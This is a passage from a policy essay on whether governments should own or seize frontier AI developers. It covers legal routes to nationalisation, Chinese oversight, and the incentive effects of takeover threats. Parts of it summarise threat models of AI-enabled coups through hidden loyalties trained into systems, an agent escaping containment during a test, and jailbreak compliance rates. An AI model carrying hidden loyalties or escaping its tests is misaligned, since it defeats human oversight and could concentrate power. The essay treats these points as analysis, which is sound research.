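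### A private check or an unelected veto

On one reading, Anthropic acted as a check on the state. "Lawful" is a weak limit if Congress hasn't yet considered what AI can do. An agency might lawfully collect many separate records about each person, and an AI system could combine them for a whole population, which no human staff could do. By refusing, Anthropic made the question public before the military had settled it privately.

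On the other reading, Anthropic was claiming a power that belongs to voters. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said "unelected tech executives" should not decide them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that invoking national security shouldn't end judicial review, but objects to a vendor keeping control over the military's lawful uses of essential technology. The Pentagon's best evidence is its claim that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two restrictions.

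A company that refuses the government has less power if the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. When the government has other vendors, one company's refusal isn't a veto, but it also does little to stop the government from using AI for surveillance. If only one developer had a good enough model, its refusal would be both an effective check and a veto. The Cairo Review expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable.

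Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Then the public would not have to rely on a company to set those limits, and no company would overrule elected officials by doing so.

Nationalisation would probably have prevented the dispute from becoming public. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the First Amendment doesn't protect what government employees say as part of their official duties. The head of a state laboratory who objected to autonomous weapons could have resigned, but would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit against the president, as Anthropic did in California.

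### Thierer's case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that any state control of AI companies, even a minority stake, will politicise them. Officials would decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would compete to please officials. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, who took charge of the board in the 1970s, concluded that airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

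Thierer worries most about speech. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' remarks about Trump. Officials with similar influence over an AI developer could press it to change its models' answers.

These examples involve regulators rather than owners, so they count at least as much against giving a regulator broad discretion over private companies, which Thierer also opposes. Lin's finding that officials retaliated against Anthropic is another such example, since the government owned none of the company. Private ownership doesn't prevent political pressure, but it leaves someone with the money and legal standing to fight it in court.

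The usual reply is that private AI companies don't answer to voters. Their executives can change how a chatbot discusses an election without asking anyone, and the Constitution doesn't oblige them to treat users' opinions fairly. It might impose more duties on a state-owned developer. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for rejecting a political billboard. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak because the government had created it and controlled its board. Users of a state-owned chatbot could make similar claims, but a ruling might take years, whereas a private company's dissatisfied customers can switch to another chatbot in minutes.

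### When one group controls the most advanced AI

All these checks rely on people who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that protection. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would need far fewer people.

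Suppose each person a plot depends on has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance that all of them go along. One that needs only five has a 77 per cent chance. (The figures are invented, and real people influence each other, which could make refusal either more or less likely.)

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train personal loyalty into systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. A company's chief executive could pose these dangers as easily as a president.

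A single advanced project makes sole access more likely, because no rival would have comparable AI to expose or resist a plot. Elections and court rulings wouldn't help much against a group that could ignore them, since judges rely on others to enforce their decisions. Davidson and his co-authors recommend against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Their argument concerns future systems, since no existing AI could replace an army or a civil service, and it is weaker if several groups develop such systems at about the same time.

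### Seven safeguards for a central project

If the United States did build one central project, it could design in some checks from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should, but proposes seven:

1. **Reporting upwards.** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Urgent warnings would use something like the government's CRITIC system, which cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Staff could also send a formal dissent to a panel, with someone else representing them so that they stayed anonymous.
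2. **Powers to pause.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.
3. **A board with binding authority.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts. Before training, after its first stage, before internal use and before each expansion of a model's permissions, staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe.
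4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** A specialised inspector general could check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risks weren't also the ones measuring them.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It would track rival countries' progress and prepare plans for emergencies such as threats of attack, theft of the model or a power grab inside the project.
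6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty limiting AI, possibly including controls built into chips. This work could be less secret than the rest and could involve other countries.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board would limit what AI systems could do when helping to build their successors, and oversight would increase as they sped the work up.

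As Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules strictly would probably have to pause. A government that had built the project to beat China might find that hard to accept.

The safeguards are better designed to prevent accidents than abuse by the project's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power mostly outside the paper's scope, and only the plan for dealing with power grabs addresses it directly. The proposed board is modelled on the nuclear weapons safety board. It would have binding powers, but a president could leave its seats empty too. A president might also dismiss an inspector general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

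*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes measures to address this gap. Developers would train their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and outside experts would check the systems for hidden loyalties. Several bodies, including Congress and the courts, would have access to powerful AI. The military would buy its AI from more than one supplier, which would be difficult under a single national project.

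## What state-backed AI developers have done

No government has built a central project like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, but a few own or fund AI developers. China also has considerable control over what its private developers release. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering", in which the companies stay private and officials influence them through permits, shares, money, chips and export rules.

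### Filing before a public launch

Since August 2023 a company has had to file with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer checks its training data and tests its model's answers against a national standard.
2. It sends the results to the local office of the CAC, which can run its own tests and ask for changes.
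3. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the developer must display the filing number.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* reports 988 filed services and 598 registered apps by 30 June 2026. Fifteen months earlier there were 346 filed services, including DeepSeek's, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

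The tests mostly check what a model says. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 version of the standard, lists more than 30 risks, including bias, leaks of personal data and some that concern China's political system and history. A developer asks its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a list of permitted ones. The permitted list includes questions about Chinese politics, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid the subject. The national standard that has since replaced this version covers training data, the model itself and the provider's safety measures, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

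China's filing requirement is probably the closest any country comes to approval before release, but it covers only services offered to the public in China. Developers can use unfiled models internally, so the requirement would not cover an agent that escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July. New ethics rules go a little further. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that research on models that can sway public opinion, or on highly autonomous decision-making systems, now needs an expert review organised by the authorities. Projects that already have regulatory approval in the relevant area are exempt.

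Passing a content test is weak evidence that a model will resist severe misuse. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese products. It also ran the downloaded model without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, though anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

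### Special shares, state funds and computing power

The Chinese state also buys very small stakes that carry unusual rights. In January 2023 a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reported that the purpose was tighter control of content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, and that the subsidiary's new director had the same name as a mid-level CAC official. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content.

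The same fund has stakes in the social network Weibo and in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, says these stakes let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions. A student brief from GW Law describes the stakes as a move away from using fines to control technology companies.

Alibaba and ByteDance are now among China's largest AI developers, so a state-appointed director might one day vote on whether to release a model. There seems to be no public case of such a director delaying or stopping a release. The state bought these shares to control what people read and watch, and it already regulates chatbots through the filing system.

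DeepSeek is a more direct case. In June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion from outsiders and from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was a state fund for AI, which invested directly, got voting rights and can sell when it likes, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. (The account comes from Reuters, which could not verify it independently.)

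The fund's small stake gives its vote in DeepSeek little weight. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* puts the fund's investment at about $150 million, well below its original plans, which at one point included leading the round. At a valuation of $50 billion, that would buy 0.3 per cent of the company. Liang controls roughly 84 per cent, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026). If the fund has any influence over releases, it comes from being owned by the state.

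State money may become more important. In October DeepSeek raised nearly another $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Developers also have fewer alternatives to it now. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that foreign investors took part in 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 but about 20 per cent in 2023.

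Officials can also reward cooperation with computing power, because American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. The Cairo Review describes government plans to buy and lease computing services, direct capacity nationally, and press state-owned companies to build more. A developer that depends on this supply has a reason to keep officials happy. The scarcity may also hurt safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites several people who said it leaves Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing, though this argument also suits anyone who wants the controls lifted.

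### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register any export of these technologies in advance.

A frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

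- **Training computation** of at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53. The largest Chinese training runs have used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, a fifth of that.
- **Size** of at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Four Chinese models were already that large.
- **Rank** in the world's top ten on a recognised list, whether for performance, use, safety or something else.

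Much of this aims to keep technology in China. Registration is also required before a Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner. That would cover cases like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing had that deal reversed.

Other parts of the draft target severe misuse. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft bans the export of AI that is very good at producing malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. A developer would have to test for these abilities to know whether the ban applied. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the ban covers only exports, so a company could presumably still offer a banned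 model inside China if the model passed the filing.

The effect on open releases is uncertain. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases that fall under the licensing rules would get "automatic" licences. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, though an official suggested these would be quicker. Foreign customers would not need a licence to use frontier models through apps and online access. Colville thinks the priority is to monitor releases, but points out that the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block them. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently. It isn't clear whether the draft would have required a licence for it.

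### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Asia Society found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as legal compliance, and that regulators still focus on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some support to this. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and two of the areas. "Current harms" covers tests of harmful output, privacy, past incidents and military use. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders.

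| Developer | Country | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D− | F |
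| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, but both failed risk assessment. One would expect this if the state makes companies test what their models say but not what the models could help someone do. But DeepSeek faces the same rules and scored worse on current harms, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework. The reviewers thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts, and called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks to government guidance. Z.ai promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A year later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that no Chinese company had kept its promises from the summit.

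The index measures disclosure better than it measures safety. It relies mainly on public information and on what companies say about themselves, which the institute can't verify. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. Some of the indicators also favour companies that deal with Western institutions. A developer can lose marks for not signing a European code or for not answering the institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this bias. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

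Private shareholders or founders control all nine companies, so the grades can't show whether state ownership helps. They do show that neither private ownership nor strict law guarantees a good grade, since Mistral came last under the European Union's AI Act. (The Act's fines weren't yet available when the reviewers did their grading.)

China's state-backed laboratories publish more about severe risks than its companies do. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework for managing severe risks, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tested Chinese and American models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory put none of the models in its most dangerous category. A state-backed testing institute has since added frontier risks to its own benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These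 bodies have less to lose from publishing bad results than DeepSeek does, because they don't depend on selling a leading model.

### Developers in Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and India

Two developers outside China are closer to being publicly owned in the ordinary sense. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, belongs to Abu Dhabi's government. The other developer is a group made up of two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, which together built Apertus. The table compares the largest model each developer had released by late 2025.

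| | Falcon 180B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Abu Dhabi's government, through its research council | Swiss public universities, which the federal government funds |
| Release | September 2023; weights free to download, with limits on harmful use and on selling access | September 2025; weights, training code, intermediate versions and the means to rebuild the training data |
| Documented safety testing | An analysis of toxic text in the training data, and a warning to users about bias | Tests for bias, toxic text and harmful requests; documents written for the EU's AI Act |
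| Training computation | About $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations | About $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations |

The last row uses a standard approximation, six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

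Colville estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, 16 times as many as Apertus and 26 times as many as Falcon 180B. Better training methods have since widened the gap in ability.

Leading companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks, but neither developer seems to have published such tests. This is fairly easy to defend for Apertus, because stronger models were already free to download in September 2025, and publishing one more probably added very little to what a malicious user could do. It is harder to defend for TII, which signed the same Seoul promises as Z.ai and does not appear to have published a framework either.

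Both developers have been open under public ownership. Outsiders can inspect how Apertus was built in far more detail than any leading private model. TII first asked commercial users of an earlier Falcon model for royalties, then dropped the demand within days, a decision that is easier for an owner that doesn't need the money. But openness is a common strategy for developers that are behind and want users, and private Chinese companies follow it too.

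India may become a part-owner of an AI developer by converting a subsidy into shares. The government has allocated 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup that builds models for Indian languages, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*. The state subsidises up to 40 per cent of the cost of such computing, notes Raj in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*. In mid-2026 it was reportedly considering taking 1 to 2 per cent of the company in return. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* gives a valuation of $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. A stake of that size would give the government a small return on its subsidy and very few votes, and would matter less to Sarvam than the government's control over the chips.

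Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, doubts that a state can own AI the way it owns a power station, because much of a model's value lies in researchers who can leave. This corresponds to $\lambda$ close to 1 in the Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model.

### What so few cases can show

No state-owned developer seems to have had to decide whether to release one of the world's most capable models. Wu Dao 2.0, which the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 but used only a fraction of them at a time, so it was much less powerful than its size suggested. Russia's state-controlled Sberbank, Saudi Arabia's Humain and the state-owned China Telecom have also built models, but none of them is close to the best.

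The effect of ownership is also hard to separate from other influences. Apertus comes from universities in a wealthy democracy and has no commercial or military deadline. TII works for a monarchy with few laws on AI. A developer whose models are weak has little reason to test for catastrophic risks, whoever owns it. If TII had tested more, the cause might have been its government, its staff or foreign pressure.

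Falcon 180B is the closest available case to a useful test. When TII published its weights, it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, and it performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two months earlier Meta, a private company, had published the weights of Llama 2 with a long account of its safety work, which included having more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers. That comparison favours the private developer. But in the same month as Falcon 180B, Mistral, also private, published the weights of its first model and told users that it had no moderation mechanism.

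## What a takeover would require and how the prospect changes behaviour

The developers in Abu Dhabi and Switzerland were public from the start, but to nationalise OpenAI or Anthropic, the US government would have to take the company from its shareholders. The legal route it chose would largely determine how much the shareholders were paid. Even if no takeover happens, owners who think they might lose a company may run it differently.

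### An act of Congress

Congress could pass a law transferring a developer's shares to the government. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which courts normally take to mean the market value at the time of the taking, excluding any change in value that the taking itself caused. Shareholders who thought the payment too low could sue for more.

Nationalising Anthropic would be extremely expensive. It listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* reports that its value passed $2 trillion around midday and ended the day at about $1.75 trillion, so the price of a takeover that day could have differed by a quarter of a trillion dollars depending on the hour. The closing value roughly equals the US federal deficit for the 2025 fiscal year.

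The government would also inherit Anthropic's spending commitments. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has signed deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it in the next 12 months. By comparison, the federal government spends about $200 billion a year on all research and development. Revenue from customers would cover part of the cost, but only if the government kept selling to them, and a government that took over Anthropic to slow it down might not want to.

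Congress has ways to pay less. It could buy just over half the shares for about $900 billion, though to gain control it would also have to override the founders' special votes by law. Rules that lower a company's value usually require no compensation, so the government could regulate a developer heavily and later buy it at a lower price. It could also take control for a limited time. After President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, Congress promised their owners a yearly payment based on their average income over three earlier years. That formula would work poorly for Anthropic, which makes no profit under standard accounting rules and gets nearly all its value from expected future earnings.

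Senator Sanders's bill avoids paying for half the shares by treating their transfer as a tax. Shareholders would probably argue in court that the transfer is actually a taking.

### What two Senate texts propose

Congress is not close to passing such a law, but two Senate texts mention the idea. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the first in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. The programme's tasks would include drawing up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill doesn't define nationalisation or give anyone the power to carry it out.

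The bill's other provisions would have a more immediate effect. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The state could therefore hold a copy of every frontier model without owning any developer. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced.

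Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released the second text, which is nearly 300 pages long, as a discussion draft in March 2026. The Cairo Review reports that it too refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", and reads this as an early sign of contingency planning. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the same kind of testing programme but leaves out nationalisation, which suggests that Blackburn isn't keen to publicise it.

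*The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) objects that the Energy Department couldn't keep model weights safe. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. The paper concedes that private developers' security is sometimes inadequate too. The department's record is also a serious objection to nationalisation, unless a state laboratory had much better security.

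### The Defense Production Act

A president might prefer to use an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. A manager who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. But the owners keep the company, and the government pays for what it orders. The original Act also let the president requisition property, a power Congress allowed to lapse in 1953.

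When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, Lawfare wrote that its reach depends on what the government demands. An order for the version of Claude Anthropic already sold would look fairly similar to an ordinary priority contract. Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon might instead force the company to adapt its model without built-in safety limits. That is closer to making a company design a product it has never offered, and the legal case for it is weaker. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat within days, so no court had to decide.

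A less well-known power, in a section of the military draft law dating from 1948, goes further. It lets the president take over, for fair payment, the plant of a company that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress had factories in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether the section covers a model or a research laboratory. Even if it does, the president could use it only to get something for the military, so it would be poorly suited to stopping a release.

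### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law authorised this, so Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, and the companies got their mills back.

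Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman's claim was weak under this test because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize companies in labour disputes five years earlier. Congress has not rejected the seizure of AI developers, so a president might have a slightly better argument today, but would probably still lose without a law authorising the seizure.

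Winning in court might not restore what an AI company had lost. The steel companies got back the same mills after eight weeks. Officials who took control of OpenAI could copy its model weights within hours, and no judge could be sure that they had later deleted every copy.

### Rescuing a developer that fails

A takeover costs far less when a company has run out of money. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed American home loans, were close to collapse in September 2008. Their regulator took control of them under a law Congress had passed less than six weeks earlier, and replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Fannie Mae's shares fell from about $7 to 73 cents on the next trading day.

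Shareholders have a weak claim to compensation in such a case, because their shares might have been worthless without the rescue. A former chief executive of the insurer AIG sued over its similar rescue. In 2015 a judge found that the government acted illegally by demanding most of AIG's shares, but awarded no money because bankruptcy would have left shareholders with nothing. An appeals court later threw out the finding of illegality.

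The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the US government to be ready to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, from August 2026, they argue that frontier models may never be a good business, because each one is expensive to train and loses its value within months, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. Under their proposal, the government would split each company in half. Research would go to something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and data centres would become local or regional utilities, like water companies. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

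So far investors have remained eager to invest. Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first planned, and raised $81 billion. But Ortutay notes that Anthropic will probably need more money soon, and OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

Kalash warns against bailing out unprofitable AI companies and against governments becoming buyers of last resort. Schneier and Sanders's plan wouldn't bail out shareholders, but lenders and chip suppliers might still benefit if the government took on a company's debts and contracts. The government could avoid most of those obligations by buying only the useful parts of the company in bankruptcy court. Congress would almost certainly have to approve the money, because the 2008 rescues relied on laws written for finance and the Federal Reserve has been barred from rescuing individual companies since 2010.

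The plan's timing limits how much it would help safety. If OpenAI failed because anyone could download an equally good model, taking over the company would do little to contain dangerous abilities. If OpenAI had a dangerous model that nobody else could match, investors would probably value the company highly and the government would have to pay full price. Google and the other remaining developers would also keep racing. The plan would help most if a bankrupt developer still had a model worth stealing, because a bankruptcy sale normally favours the highest bidder and the researchers guarding the model might already have left.

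### How the threat of a takeover changes incentives

Let $q$ be the chance of a takeover, and $k$ the share of the company's value that its owners would then receive. On average they expect to keep

$$1 - q + qk$$

of what the company is worth. With $q = 0.2$ and $k = 0.5$, this is 0.9, so the threat works like a 10 per cent tax on the company's future. If shareholders did as badly as Fannie Mae's, with $k$ near 0.1, they would expect to keep 0.82.

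With full compensation, $k = 1$ and owners expect to keep everything, however likely a takeover is. This causes a different problem, which the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro described for land in 1984. Someone who knows the government will pay in full has no reason not to build a house where a road may soon go. Likewise, fully compensated shareholders have no financial reason to avoid building a model so dangerous that the government has to seize it. Founders who care about keeping control might still try to avoid a takeover, since nobody would compensate them for losing it.

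When owners expect only partial compensation, they require a higher return from any investment that pays off later. Suppose a $10 billion training run would produce a model worth $11 billion. If the prospect of a takeover reduces that value to the owners by 10%, to $9.9 billion, the company cancels the run. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might welcome this, but the same arithmetic applies to safety research that takes years to pay off.

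A model that already exists is different. Suppose a developer could earn $10 billion by releasing it now, or $10.5 billion by testing it for another year first. Without the threat it would wait. With the threat, waiting is worth only $9.45 billion, so it releases the model now. A year's delay would have to raise profits by at least 11 per cent to be worthwhile. (The figures are invented, and assume that the company can keep whatever it earns before a takeover.)

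### What oil companies did

Oil provides the most evidence because governments have nationalised it so often. In 1971, Venezuela passed a law that would hand oil companies' concessions and equipment to the state when the concessions ended, mostly from 1983. Its output fell from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 to 2.3 million in 1976, the year it nationalised the industry. Higher taxes and government limits on production also contributed to the fall.

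The economist Ali Johany argued that oil companies in the Persian Gulf did the reverse, pumping as fast as they could in the early 1970s because they expected to lose their concessions. World demand was also growing quickly, which is a simpler explanation for at least some of the increase in output.

Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon reconciled these patterns in 2000 by comparing oil with forests across many countries. They found that insecure ownership slowed oil production, which requires expensive wells, but sped up forest clearing, which requires little investment. Training the next frontier model also requires a large investment, while releasing a finished one requires little more. A threat of nationalisation could therefore reduce investment in future models while encouraging developers to release their current ones too early.

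The threat of a takeover also discourages openness. If $k = 0.5$ and the company is worth $1.75 trillion, each percentage point added to the chance of a takeover costs its owners $8.75 billion. A developer that discovers an alarming ability in its model may well expect the news to add a point or more, while California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million. Art Durnev and Sergei Guriev found some evidence of such concealment in a study of 72 industries in 51 countries. Where governments were likely to seize profits, companies whose profits rose with the oil price disclosed less about themselves. Those companies were hiding profits, but a developer that feared a takeover would have reason to hide hazards as well.

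Companies can also try to move assets out of a government's reach. In 2005 and 2006 ExxonMobil put its Venezuelan investments under a Dutch company, which brought them under a treaty between the Netherlands and Venezuela. Venezuela nationalised the projects in 2007, and an international tribunal later accepted that the treaty covered the dispute. A model's weights are far easier to move than an oil field, but data centres and researchers are not. The Fable 5 order of June 2026 also suggests that Washington would use export controls to stop a developer sending its best model abroad.

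The threat of a takeover could also encourage safety work. If that work made a takeover one percentage point less likely, shareholders should be willing to spend up to $8.75 billion on it. There is evidence that companies respond to threats in this way, though it concerns the threat of regulation rather than takeover. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that chemical emissions fell faster around 1990 in American states with more members of environmental groups, where strict new laws were more likely.

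Oil companies tried to keep their concessions mainly by offering money. In 1950 Aramco, the American company that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, agreed to share its profits equally with the Saudi government, which postponed state ownership by more than twenty years. A threatened company gives the government whatever the government seems to want, so an AI developer will respond with safety work only if it believes unsafe conduct would trigger a takeover.

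### What executives said in 2026

Some prominent people in the industry think concerns other than safety are more likely to trigger a takeover. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, predicted that the industry would bring nationalisation on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces, and Elon Musk called this a "good point", according to Futurism. If a developer believed Karp, it would try to please the Pentagon.

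*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Altman admitting that OpenAI's deal "was definitely rushed". Altman said OpenAI had wanted to calm the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic, which could hurt the whole industry. Kahn, not Altman, added that the conflict raised the prospect of nationalisation, and Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports Altman saying that the government had not threatened OpenAI. But Altman also said that many of the public's questions about the deal came down to whether the state should nationalise AI. He had certainly thought about nationalisation, then, but this is weak evidence that the prospect of it caused the deal.

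David Sacks opposes nationalisation because "Central Government AI" could become a tool for censorship and surveillance. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*, he responded to Senator Sanders's plan in June by partly blaming AI executives for its appeal, because they keep predicting enormous job losses. Sacks doesn't believe those predictions, but executives who do could conclude that honest warnings make a takeover more likely.

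OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake is closer to Aramco's strategy. Kalash suggests that a small public stake could give AI companies political cover, since they could say they were sharing their gains with society.

There is little sign that the threat has reduced investment. Less than three weeks before Anthropic's listing, Ackerman had publicly called for AI companies to be nationalised, and Senator Sanders's bill had been before Congress for five months. Investors still bought more shares than Anthropic had first offered. They probably thought that a takeover was very unlikely or that the courts would make the government pay in full. The government's stake in Intel didn't frighten investors away, as Dolan points out, but the government bought that stake, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to a seizure.

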